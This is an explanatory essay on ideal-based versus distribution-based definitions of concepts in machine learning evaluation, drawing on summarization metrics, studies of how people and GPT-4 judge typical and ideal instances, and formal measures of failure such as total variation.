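# Defining concepts by ideals or by actual instances when evaluating machine learning models

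## What are the two ways of defining a concept?

Researchers evaluate machine learning models by testing, for example, whether an answer is true, a post breaks a rule, or a decision is fair. Each test depends on how evaluators define the concept, which they can do in two broad ways. They can describe an ideal instance and compare the model's outputs with it. Or they can collect actual instances, or judgments people have actually made, and define the concept from those. The same output can fail under one definition and succeed under the other.

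In automatic summarization, where a model shortens a document, researchers have tried both ways of defining a good summary on the same articles. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked judges to rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news stories against four requirements. A good summary should be coherent, with sentences that build into an organised account; consistent, with every statement supported by the source; fluent, with no grammatical or formatting errors in its individual sentences; and relevant, with only important content. These requirements don't depend on how people actually summarize the news, so coherence would still be required even if every journalist wrote incoherent summaries.

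Instead of using the list, one could define a good summary by actual examples. The stories came from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which pairs articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two websites published alongside them. For each of 100 articles, crowd workers later wrote ten more summaries, making eleven human summaries per article and 1,100 in total. *References Matter* (2025) uses this collection to study how much automatic scores depend on whose summary a model has to match. A good summary could then be defined as one that resembles those 1,100 texts. Common scoring methods come close to using this definition. ROUGE, which appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers that *References Matter* surveyed, counts the word sequences that a model's summary shares with summaries by people, on the assumption that more human-like output is better.

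The two definitions disagree even about the human summaries. Fabbri and colleagues recruited three expert judges, who applied the four requirements and gave the websites' own highlights an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. Summaries by BART, a language model from 2019, got 4.18 and 4.25. One set of highlights, for a story about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with "click here for the latest manchester united news", and the experts gave it 2.3 for relevance. That line is a defect under the four requirements, but under the definition by actual instances it is part of what news sites offer readers in place of a summary, and it counts in proportion to how often such lines appear.

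### The definitions and their names

An *ideal-based definition* says what an instance of the concept should be like, even if no actual instance is like that. It states a *standard*, the criterion that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For summaries, the standard is the four requirements. A *distribution-based definition* takes the concept to be what its actual instances, or people's actual judgments, show, including how often each occurs. The evaluator then compares the model with a *reference distribution*, the observed frequencies of instances or judgments in a named population.

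The words "with their frequencies" matter because an average may not describe any individual. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers for fresh summaries and asked annotators to compare these with the output of the best model they had tested. The two did about equally well on aggregate, but each annotator had a stable preference, some for the freelancers and some for the model. "No preference" therefore describes the average but not the annotators. The summaries also vary. *References Matter* scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same article, and the highest and lowest scores on one version of ROUGE differed by about 35 points on average, on a scale of 100. The average of the instances, called their *central tendency*, omits this variation.

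Evaluators need to name the population for a similar reason. Fabbri and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the summaries, under the same instructions as the experts, and the two groups' scores were almost uncorrelated. On an ideal-based definition, at least one group measured badly, and the researchers relied on the experts when they later assessed automatic scores. On a distribution-based definition, the groups are two populations, each with its own reference distribution, and the evaluator has to say which one the model should match.

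An ideal may have no actual instance. Some summaries do meet the four requirements. For example, the experts gave full marks on all four to a model's summary of a story about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover. But no text may ever have met a stricter standard, such as that a summary contain exactly what each of its readers needs. Summaries could still be ranked by how close they come to that standard. A distribution-based definition depends on actual instances, because without any summaries, or any judgments of them, there are no frequencies to observe.

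The two ways of defining a concept have no settled names. *Normative* and *descriptive* are probably the most common in current work on language models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses both in its title, and *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) builds a benchmark on them by giving a model the same scenario twice, once with the question "who should be selected?" and once with "who is likely to be selected?". The second paper traces the contrast to David Hume's distinction between describing what is and prescribing what ought to be, and some writers accordingly prefer *prescriptive* and *descriptive*. Psychologists speak of ideals and central tendency, as Lawrence Barsalou did in the title of a 1985 paper on categories, or more loosely of the ideal and the average. The word *normative* can mislead people who read across disciplines, because "normative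 data" in psychology are usually a reference distribution showing what is typical of a population.

### Benchmarks, labels and validity

A *benchmark* is a standing test that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. The stored answer to a test item is called its *label*.

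The source of the labels doesn't matter for arithmetic, but for other tasks they mostly come from people, and people disagree. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify how widely a cultural norm applies, includes a validation study in which two trained annotators answer every item independently. A third person settles their disagreements to produce "gold human labels". This procedure is based on the assumption that each item has one right answer, which a careful person can find. An evaluator who wanted to use the distribution of people's answers as the reference would have recruited more annotators and kept the disagreements.

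*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. It cannot be assessed until the concept is defined. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested phenomenon. Even a long definition could leave open whether it means harmless according to a written policy or harmless in the eyes of most users.

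The same score can also be valid for one definition and nearly useless for the other. Fabbri and colleagues ranked models by one widely used form of ROUGE and by the experts' ratings of coherence, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a serious problem if the score is meant to stand for the coherence requirement, but it is little evidence of whether the score captures resemblance to human summaries, which is what ROUGE counts.

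Examples still appeal to evaluators because they take less effort to use. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) notes that human judges find it simpler to compare a summary with a given reference than to assess it directly, because direct assessment requires a well-designed scoring scheme and a good understanding of the source document.

### Contrasts that resemble this one

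Philosophers distinguish a concept's *extension*, the set of things it refers to, from its *intension*, the properties that determine what belongs in the set. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) illustrates Gottlob Frege's related distinction between sense and reference with "two plus two" and "the square root of 16", which have the same referent but describe it differently. The ideal-based and distribution-based definitions each have both an intension and an extension, so the difference between them is not the difference between intension and extension. On the ideal-based definition, the intension of "good summary" is the four requirements, and its extension is every text that meets them. On the distribution-based definition, the intension is something like "resembles what people write, in the proportions in which they write it", and the extension is the set of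 texts that fit this description. The definitions differ in whether the properties are based on what someone wants of a summary or on what summaries are actually like.

Either kind of definition can be given as a rule or through examples. The 1,100 human summaries average about 226 characters, so "a news summary runs to about 226 characters" is an explicit rule, but it only describes the average. Examples can also serve an ideal. The usual news datasets took their reference summaries from existing text, using website highlights in CNN/DailyMail and the bold sentences at the top of BBC articles in XSUM. Annotators working for Zhang and colleagues judged only 37% of a sample of the BBC sentences faithful to the rest of the article. The researchers called the references in these datasets low in quality and hired the freelance writers to supply better ones. Both sets of references are examples,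 but calling the old ones low in quality makes sense only if there is a standard they missed, and the researchers wanted the new ones because they expected them to meet it.

A normative standard need not be moral either. A capitalization error, for example, breaks the fluency requirement but is not a moral wrong. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) has human annotators rate separately how far a moral standard and several non-moral standards apply to an item, and they can also answer that the item judges nobody. An evaluator can also treat moral opinion descriptively, by asking what share of a country's population condemns a practice and whether a model reproduces that share. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis whose later chapters develop a World Values Benchmark, argues for evaluations of this broad kind that are "descriptive, pluralist, and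 contestable".

### Older theories of what a concept is

Philosophers and psychologists studied this question long before machine learning existed. According to the *classical theory*, as Laurence and Margolis set it out, most concepts encode necessary and sufficient conditions for applying them. In their example, someone is a bachelor exactly when they are unmarried, male and adult. Law depends on definitions of this form. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (2024) recalls from jury service that a conviction for receiving stolen goods required the jury to find that the accused had the property, that someone had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew this.

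Everyday concepts are hard to define this way. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the things people call games seem to have no single feature in common, but overlap like the resemblances among members of a family. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis developed this idea into *prototype theory*, which holds that a concept represents the central tendency of a category and that a thing belongs if it is similar enough. Categories therefore have vague boundaries, and some members are more typical than others, a finding that led to a long line of experiments. When Hampton interviewed people about eight ordinary category terms for his doctoral research, only four had features that could provide a necessary rule for membership.

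The classical theory corresponds only loosely to defining concepts by ideals, and prototype theory only loosely to defining them by distributions. The classical conditions for "bachelor" determine who is one but not what a bachelor should be like, and a prototype keeps the centre of a category but omits most of the frequencies. Hampton observes that prototypes are collections of properties, so they can represent unicorns and talking mice, which have no instances, as easily as real animals. He also describes a 1968 experiment in which participants learned to sort dot patterns that were distortions of a hidden original, and then easily classified the original, which they had never seen. A concept that lacks an instance is therefore not necessarily an ideal, because an average can lack one too.

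The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a view much closer to the distribution-based definition. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, he asks readers to imagine a space with one dimension for every property a thing can have. Each robin is a point in this space, near other robins, fairly near pigeons and some way from penguins, and birds together form a cluster. He argues that people observe how things are distributed, then form a category that roughly covers the cluster. A verbal definition such as "feathered flying things" serves to lead a listener to the right cluster, and he considers it nitpicking to object that penguins do not fly as long as the listener gets there.

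The cluster view is persuasive for birds. When a word picks out a cluster, people can use it to predict what they haven't yet seen, so someone who hears "bird" can expect feathers. The view is harder to apply to "good summary", because the clusters depend on which properties are compared. The highlights that end in an advertisement may group with the others when compared by length and wording, but not when compared by whether the article supports every line. A defender of the cluster view can reply that the grouping is a fact about the texts once the properties are chosen, and that seems right. But evaluators include support from the source among those properties because they want summaries to have it, and the clusters alone don't show which group is good.

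Whether a definition is wrong depends on what validates the concept, and Hampton proposes three sources of validation. Some concepts must match physical and social reality as experts investigate it. A person who believes that spiders are insects has either the wrong concept or, on a rival philosophical view, a sound concept and a false belief about it. Other concepts must match the usage of a linguistic community, set by custom or by explicit rules, and an error is a departure from that custom or those rules. Personal concepts, such as one drinker's private grouping of wines by taste, need not match either the world at large or anyone else's usage.

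These levels are independent of the distinction between ideals and distributions. This is clearest in the social world, which has both statutes and habits of speech. Hampton allows a single term to have a clear definition for legal or scientific purposes and an everyday meaning that depends on how the people around the speaker talk. "Good summary" can also be defined in either way. An evaluator who judges a model by the four requirements can be wrong about them if readers need something else from a summary. If the evaluator instead uses the 1,100 human texts, the error would be that those texts don't represent what people write. Finding that many of them are incoherent would not show that they are unrepresentative.

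## Do people and language models think of the average instance or the ideal one?

Psychologists usually study this question by asking people to rate how good an example of its category something is. Most people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. These *typicality* ratings are evidence of what people compare each member with. According to prototype theory, they compare it with the category's central tendency, but they could also be comparing it with an ideal.

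Diet food can show whether people judge examples by the average or by the ideal. The average diet food contains some calories, while the ideal one has none, though hardly any food reaches zero. Someone who judges by the average should pick a food with a middling number of calories as the best example. Someone who judges by the ideal should pick the food with the fewest, however unusual it is.

In a 1985 paper, Barsalou tested whether people judge typicality by the average member of a category or the ideal one. He used common categories, such as birds and furniture, and goal-derived categories, such as birthday presents. Participants rated how good an example each member was, how similar it was to the other members, how often it occurs as a member, how familiar it is, and how well it serves a goal that Barsalou had assigned to the category. For clothing, the goal question was how necessary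 it is to wear the item, as Bear and Knobe recount in *Normality* (2017). Barsalou then measured how well each rating predicted typicality, controlling for the others. Similarity to other members (central tendency) predicted typicality in the common categories but not in the goal-derived ones, whereas how well a member served the goal (its closeness to the ideal) predicted it in both. It makes sense that central tendency didn't predict typicality for birthday presents, because a bicycle and a book have little in common and the category has no obvious centre.

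*Tall Is Typical*, by Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Douglas Medin (2000), provides evidence that people use ideals to judge natural kinds, not only categories that have a purpose. The researchers asked people who work with trees, including landscapers and park workers, to rate how good an example of a tree each of many species was. These experts gave higher ratings to species that were taller and less "weedy", meaning they had fewer of the traits that make a species a nuisance. Central tendency explained little more of the variation in their ratings. Novices mostly gave high ratings to trees they had heard of. So the people who knew most about actual trees relied more on an ideal tree, perhaps because their work gives them reasons to prefer some trees to others.

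Wouter Voorspoels and colleagues used formal models to test the same question in 2010. Each model places a category's members in a space where similar members lie close together. In a prototype model, typicality falls with distance from the centre. In an exemplar model, it depends on a member's summed similarity to all the stored members. In their ideal model, typicality keeps rising the further a member lies in one direction. The ideal model accounted for people's typicality ratings better than the other two. However, the researchers found the direction by fitting the model to the ratings, so it is an ideal in a geometrical sense, and people don't necessarily value what lies at its far end.

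### What people call normal

Bear and Knobe extended the question from categories to the word "normal", which sounds like a purely statistical term. In their first study, 92 participants answered questions about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day and lies told in a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to estimate the average, ideal or normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. People apparently thought that the average person watches more television than is normal.

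Across the 20 quantities, both the judged average and the judged ideal predicted the judged normal amount, with regression weights of 0.70 and 0.33. The normal amount lay between the other two for 14 of the quantities (70%), compared with about a third expected by chance. The average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The ideal had little variation left to explain because the quantities range from a few romantic partners to two thousand calories, and any sensible estimate would track differences of that size.

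We can't infer from the 70% how often people mix the two in general, because Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. For six quantities, the amount participants considered normal didn't fall between the average and the ideal. They put the normal amount of money to cheat on taxes at $637, above the average of $605 and far above the ideal of $136. They also thought it normal to read slightly fewer books than average, but ideal to read many more. When the researchers repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions remained. They conclude that "normal" can't simply be a weighted combination of average and ideal, and suggest that people may also draw on other statistics, such as the median or the most common value.

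That suggestion points to a rival explanation of the main result. If a few people tell a great many lies and most tell a few, the mean is higher than the number a typical person tells, so a participant who reports the typical number will give an answer below the mean. Since the ideal number of lies is also below the mean, this answer would look like a pull towards the ideal. Participants put the average number of lies at 24.25 a week, the ideal number at 2.75 and the normal number at 8.43, which fits either explanation.

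A later experiment avoids the problem. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed 302 people 100 stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones. The researchers drew the best length at random for each person, so the ideal was not systematically related to the shape of the distribution. Some participants then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar. The lengths they chose depended on both the average (a weight of 0.23) and the ideal (0.32), and 47% of those lengths lay between the two. Other participants made an average stagnar, and the lengths they chose moved slightly away from the ideal. The grades therefore changed what people considered normal, but not by distorting their memory of the average.

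The effect is noisy, though, with the average and the ideal together explaining only 15% of the variation in the "normal" lengths. It also varies with the measure. In another study, participants judged whether given amounts were large or small, and the researchers used their answers to estimate the point at which an amount starts to count as large. For television this was 3.83 hours, just under the average, and across the 20 quantities the weight of the ideal was only 0.04. The ideal had more influence when the researchers measured the same thing with stagnars (0.21, against 0.37 for the average), but they had looked at the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect and recruited more, which they disclose and correct for.

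Of these studies, Bear and Knobe's work on prototypes is the most relevant to defining concepts. They wrote six descriptions for each of eight categories, including high-school teachers, salads, hospitals and grandmothers. Different groups among the 542 participants rated how average each described member was, how ideal it was, or how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. Participants rated as most average a 70-year-old grandmother who loves her grandchildren but is occasionally grumpy and prefers to be by herself. They rated a sweeter one, who tells stories and knits in front of the grandchildren, as less average but more prototypical. Averageness alone explained half of the variation in how prototypical the members seemed, and averageness and idealness together explained 87%. For salads and vacations, idealness had more weight than averageness.

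Part of this effect could come from the phrase "good example", since "good" is a word of praise. Bear and Knobe combined ratings for "good example", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" into one score because the three sets agreed fairly well. That agreement makes it unlikely that the word "good" produced the whole effect, but the combined score doesn't show how much it contributed.

The studies of television and grandmothers also do not show whether each individual thinks of a compromise between the average and the ideal. Different people judged the average and the ideal, and the analysis used each group's mean answers. A mean of 3.03 hours could come from people who each have a compromise in mind, or from a group in which some take "normal" to mean average and others take it to mean ideal. The stagnar experiment is better on this point because it compared each person's answer with the average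 and ideal that the same person had seen. About half of the answers were compromises between the two, and the rest lay outside that range.

### Two criteria for one word

Some concepts seem to keep the descriptive part and the ideal separate. In *Dual Character Concepts and the Normative Dimension of Conceptual Representation* (2013), Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman consider a person who runs experiments and analyses data for a living but doesn't care about finding the truth. People tend to agree that she is clearly a scientist in one sense, but that in another sense, given what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one at all. The same holds for "artist" and "friend", but not for "bus driver", which has no second sense that would exclude someone who drives a bus every day without enthusiasm.

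Researchers call concepts like "scientist" *dual character concepts*. They have two sets of criteria, one for the concrete things that members usually do and one for the values those activities are meant to serve. Words like "true" pick out the second set, as in "a true scientist". Bear and Knobe found that the average and the ideal combine into one amount for "normal", but the two sets of criteria for "scientist" stay separate. A person can meet one set and fail the other, and it would be odd to describe her as 60% a scientist. Raters who disagree about whether she is a scientist may agree on all the facts and on both sets of criteria, but have answered different questions.

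### The same test on GPT-4

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, applied this design to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4. In separate conversations, they asked for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and a *sample*. For the sample, they told the model to be spontaneous and enter the first number that came to mind. They asked each question ten times for each of 40 everyday quantities and got usable answers for 36 of them.

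They measured the shift with a quantity called alpha. If A is the model's average, I its ideal and S its sample, then

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The second factor is +1 when the ideal is below the average and −1 when it is above, so alpha is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing alpha by the distance between the average and the ideal puts different quantities on the same scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal. For loads of laundry in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 2.06, an ideal of 3.15 and a sample of 4.1. Alpha is therefore 2.04, and the scaled value is 1.87, which is above 1 because the sample is beyond the ideal.

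Alpha was positive for 24 of the 36 quantities. The researchers calculate that the probability of getting a result like this by chance is 0.033, and they conclude that the model's samples move from what is statistically likely towards what the model represents as ideal.

The samples themselves suggest a simpler explanation. Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint the answers that people gave to similar questions in a 2020 study by Bear and others, which makes a comparison possible. These are five of the quantities:

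| Quantity | People: average | People: ideal | People: sample | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: ideal | GPT-4: sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 6.69 | 7.84 | 7.32 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Phone checks in a day | 28.57 | 7.68 | 16.57 | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 60.57 | 35.40 | 59.10 | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 |
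| % of people who lie on a dating website | 50.56 | 13.40 | 47.20 | 55.06 | 0 | 3.27 |

GPT-4's answer of 3.7 calories a day is far from the ideal, which GPT-4 itself put at 2,000. It seems to have followed the instruction to name a number without taking the quantity into account. Of its 36 samples, 25 lie between 2 and 4. At temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable answer, the sample was exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities.

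A model that answered 3 to every question would have a positive alpha for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 had, because most of the averages are above 3 and 30 of the 36 ideals are below the average. A tendency to answer "about three" also predicts the direction of GPT-4's shifts better than the ideals do, for 34 of the 36 quantities against 24. GPT-4's sample was above the average for all eight quantities whose average was below 3, and below the average for 26 of the other 28. For sleep, exercise, and fruit and vegetables, the ideal was above the average but the sample was below it. The first experiment gives almost no support to the idea that GPT-4's samples move towards ideals.

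### The invented hobby

The results of the researchers' second experiment are harder to explain in other ways. They made up a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, with a grade for each number. In one version, they described glubbing as healthy and gave higher numbers better grades. In another, they described it as a health risk and gave lower numbers better grades. A control version favoured neither high nor low numbers. They then asked the model for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and repeated the experiment with hours that clustered around two values, 35 and 65.

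GPT-4's samples were above the mean when more glubbing was good and below it when more was bad. A preference for small numbers can't explain the upward shift. Skew can't explain it either, because the distribution was a bell curve, whose mean, median and most common value are the same. When the researchers asked for the average instead, the model's answers didn't differ significantly from the true one, so it had also learned the distribution.

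The experiment shows that a standard included in the prompt can influence GPT-4. But a prompt in which doctors urge people to glub as much as possible gives the model a reason to think that the grades matter to the answer, and nobody told it to ignore them. The experiment doesn't show whether a model uses an ideal of its own to answer a question about ordinary quantities when the prompt includes none.

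GPT-4 also rated Bear and Knobe's written examples from eight categories, including teachers, salads and grandmothers. In all eight, its mean rating for how prototypical the examples were was higher than its mean rating for how average they were, which Sivaprasad and colleagues take as evidence of a shift towards the ideal. But in six of the eight, the prototype rating was also higher than the ideal rating. For salads, the average and ideal ratings were both 4.5, and the prototype rating was 5.44. A mixture of the average and ideal ratings can't be higher than both, so part of the difference may come from GPT-4 giving higher ratings whenever the question was about prototypes.

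### The published version and later checks

The same researchers published a much larger study in 2025, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, covering 500 concepts from ten domains. The sample question no longer includes the instruction to give the first number that comes to mind, which had apparently produced all the threes. For television, the question became "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" GPT-4's sample lay on the ideal side of its average for 304 (68%) of the 444 concepts for which it gave usable answers and its average and ideal differed. The researchers also tested 13 other models, and only the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without chat training, did not show a statistically significant shift.

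This is much better evidence than the first table, though the alternative explanation from the human studies still applies. The new question is how much "a person" watches. A model could reasonably answer with a common value instead of the mean, and for many everyday quantities the common value is lower than the mean. If the ideal is also lower, that answer counts as a shift towards the ideal. The figure of 304 combines concepts whose ideal is above the average with concepts whose ideal is below it, and the result would be more convincing if the shift were equally strong in both groups.

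The same difficulty affects the study's medical example. GPT-4, acting as a doctor, estimated how many weeks patients with 35 different sets of symptoms would need to recover. In 26 cases, its estimate was on the ideal side of its own average. But the ideal recovery was shorter than the average in 30 of the 35 cases, so a general tendency to give short recovery times would produce much the same result. Either tendency would cause problems for a hospital that planned its beds around these estimates.

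Another possible cause is that models are bad at drawing samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. A model trained this way can state a distribution correctly and still fail to reproduce it when asked for one value at a time. That would fit GPT-4's repeated threes. It explains less of the published result, because a narrow range of answers doesn't have to lie on the ideal side of the average, and Sivaprasad and colleagues also found the shift, though generally a smaller one, in models without this training. Their project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

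*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, a small set of exploratory experiments from May 2026, reran the published version's three questions on GPT-4o mini for 25 everyday quantities and found no clear shift towards the ideal. The sample moved towards the ideal for 11 of them. It moved strongly towards the ideal for sleep and strongly away from it for sugary drinks, and for several quantities the model gave the same number as average, ideal and sample. This is one person's notebook, with ten runs per question on a small model from 2024, so it can't overturn the published study of 444 concepts. But it suggests that the effect depends on the model and on the choice of quantities. The models in the published study are of a similar age, so neither set of results may hold for the models of 2026.

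Alpha measures how far the sample is from the average that the model reports, but that average may be wrong. The rerun therefore also compared both with outside statistics for 24 quantities. The sample was closer to the real figure than the reported average was in 10 cases, further away in 8 and equally close in 6, so a shift away from the reported average does not always make the sample less accurate.

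### Asking for a "good" or "normal" example

There is fairly strong evidence that people mix averages and ideals, which matters to anyone who builds a test from human ratings. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can predict how much television people watch, and gets the correct answer by asking raters for a normal amount. Based on Bear and Knobe's figures, the raters would say about three hours. A model would then lose marks for answering four hours, which is what people believe the average to be, or a little over two hours, which is the ideal. The evaluator couldn't tell from the ratings alone that the reference answer is neither the average nor the ideal.

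Raters can interpret the question "Is this a good example of a news summary?" in two ways. One rater may give a low score because the text is unlike the summaries that news sites publish, and another because it leaves out the main point. The average of their scores measures neither how typical the summary is nor how good it is.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by asking separately how typical an item is and how good it is by a stated standard. The stagnar experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since people asked to make an average stagnar did not drift towards the best one. They drifted slightly the other way, so the answers may still be a little biased. Asking separately may help with models too. In the 2026 rerun, GPT-4o mini was given made-up figures with grades attached and told to ignore the grades, and its answers practically didn't shift. However, even a clear question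 about the average only elicits beliefs, so an evaluator who needs the actual frequency has to count actual instances. One group of participants thought that people tell 24 lies a week on average, while another group, in the 2020 study, thought it was fewer than ten.

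## How does the definition change what counts as a failure?

The ideal-based and distribution-based definitions each give a measure of failure. How much the two measures conflict depends on how often people fall short of the ideal.

Suppose that a model answers one question many times. Let I be the set of acceptable outputs, meaning those that meet the standard. Let p be the reference distribution, so that p(x) is the share of people in a named population who give the answer x. Let q be the model's distribution, so that q(x) is the share of the model's answers that are x. If q(I) is the total share of the model's answers that are acceptable, then

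ideal-based failure = 1 − q(I)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity: it defines a language model's error rate as the probability the model gives to the set of errors. The formula doesn't contain p, so the error rate doesn't depend on what people say. A single output can also be a failure on its own, because it either belongs to I or doesn't.

Distribution-based failure is a distance between p and q. There are several such distances, and one of the simplest is *total variation*:

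distribution-based failure = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over every possible answer. The distance is 0 if the model gives each answer exactly as often as people do, and 1 if the model and the people have no answers in common. The factor of ½ is there because a model that gives one answer too often must give others too rarely, and the sum counts both.

Total variation also measures how easily someone could tell the model's outputs from people's. If a judge is equally likely to be shown an answer from a person or from the model, the best possible judge's error rate is half of one minus the total variation. At a distance of 0 the judge can only guess and is wrong half the time, and at a distance of 1 the judge is never wrong. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) bases its evaluation on this error rate, though its footnote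 relating the error rate to total variation omits the ½ from the distance.

This kind of failure is a property of the whole set of outputs. If most people give a certain false answer, a single instance of it from a model is not unusual, and a mismatch can show only across many answers. Even an answer that no person would give adds to the distance between the model's answers and people's only in proportion to how often the model gives it. An evaluator therefore needs many samples for each question, or the model's probabilities.

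An evaluator who looks at outputs one at a time can miss a loss of variety. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how typical single sentences were, and used the ratings to estimate how hard it is to tell a model's sentences from people's, on a scale where 1 means they can't be told apart. News headlines from one model scored 0.58. When the researchers lowered the model's temperature, so that it favoured likely words more strongly, individual headlines became more convincing and the score rose to 0.92. But the headlines as a set had become less like people's. A second score, which also used the model's own probabilities to detect the loss of variety, fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

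### Three models and one misconception

The table scores three hypothetical models on a question about a common misconception, which has one true answer and one popular false answer. In the reference population, 30% of people give the true answer and 70% give the false one. Model A always gives the true answer, Model B gives each answer as often as the population does, and Model C always gives the false answer. The third score, in the last column, is how often each model matches the label chosen by majority vote, which here is the false answer.

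| Model | True answers | Ideal-based failure | Distribution-based failure | Score against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0.7 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0 | 70% |
| C | 0% | 1 | 0.3 | 100% |

For Model A, the distance is ½(|0.3 − 1| + |0.7 − 0|) = 0.7. For Model C, it is ½(|0.3 − 0| + |0.7 − 1|) = 0.3. Of the three models, Model A is best for an evaluator who wants true answers, and Model B for one who wants to know what people would say.

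Model C is worse than Model B by both measures, yet it gets a perfect score against the majority label. A majority label is therefore neither an ideal-based definition nor a distribution-based one. It depends on people's actual answers, so it can be false. But it records only the most common answer, so it would have been the same if 51% of people had given the false answer instead of 70%.

A majority label can still be a good substitute for the standard. If 70% of people had given the true answer, the majority label would have been true, and Model A would have scored 100%. But this works only when the majority is right, and the label doesn't show whether it is. A majority label is a poor substitute for the distribution of answers wherever people are divided, including on questions where annotators disagree and none of them is mistaken.

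The distance also doesn't show whether a model gives true answers more or less often than the population. A model that gave true answers 60% of the time would be 0.3 away from the population, as far as Model C, which never gives true answers. An evaluator who reported only the distance would rate as equally bad a model that corrects some of people's mistakes and one that exaggerates them.

### Why a model can't always satisfy both

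Models A and B each have a failure of 0.7 on one measure. No model can avoid this conflict by doing well on both measures, because the total variation between two distributions limits how much their probabilities can differ on any set of outputs.

To see why, divide the outputs into those that people give more often than the model and those that the model gives more often. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess on one side equals the total excess on the other, and each is equal to the total variation. Now compare how much probability p and q give to the acceptable set I. The difference p(I) − q(I) adds up the excesses for the outputs in I, some positive and some negative, so it can't be larger than the sum of all the positive ones. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives

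total variation ≥ |p(I) − q(I)|

If a model never fails the standard, q(I) = 1, so its distance from people is at least 1 − p(I), the people's own error rate. More generally, a model's ideal-based failure and distribution-based failure add up to at least that rate. The sum is 0.7 for Models A and B, which is the lowest possible value, and 1.3 for Model C.

The result gives only the minimum distance between people's answers and those of a model that meets the standard. Suppose a question has two true answers, which 20% and 10% of people give, while the other 70% answer wrongly. A model that always gives the more popular true answer meets the standard, and its distance from people is 0.8. A model that gives the two true answers in a 2:1 ratio is just as truthful, but its distance is 0.7. The standard rules out the wrong answers that 70% of people give, but a model can meet it and still keep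 the variety among the true answers.

The conflict disappears when people make no errors, since a model that copied them perfectly would then meet the standard every time. However, a model has to learn to copy them from limited data. Kalai and colleagues study this case, with training text that contains no errors at all, and still conclude that a model trained to fit the text should be expected to make some. Their argument treats the model as a classifier that has to separate valid statements from plausible false ones, given equal numbers of each, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If m is the classifier's error rate, E the set of plausible errors and |I| and |E| the sizes of the two sets, then

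1 − q(I) ≥ 2m − |I|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it rates as likely and their total probability in the training text. Like |p(I) − q(I)|, δ can't be larger than the total variation. A model that can't distinguish valid statements from errors therefore either makes errors or fits its training text badly.

For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also argues that a model that predicts text well will produce some false output even when its training data contain no factual errors.

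A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", if the standard accepts that answer, but it would then fit the text badly. So Kalai and colleagues claim only that a language model with a good statistical fit should be expected to make errors, not that every language model must.

### What each score rewards

Evaluators usually report a score such as accuracy rather than calculating 1 − q(I) or total variation directly. The choice of score can determine which model ranks first even when the labels stay the same.

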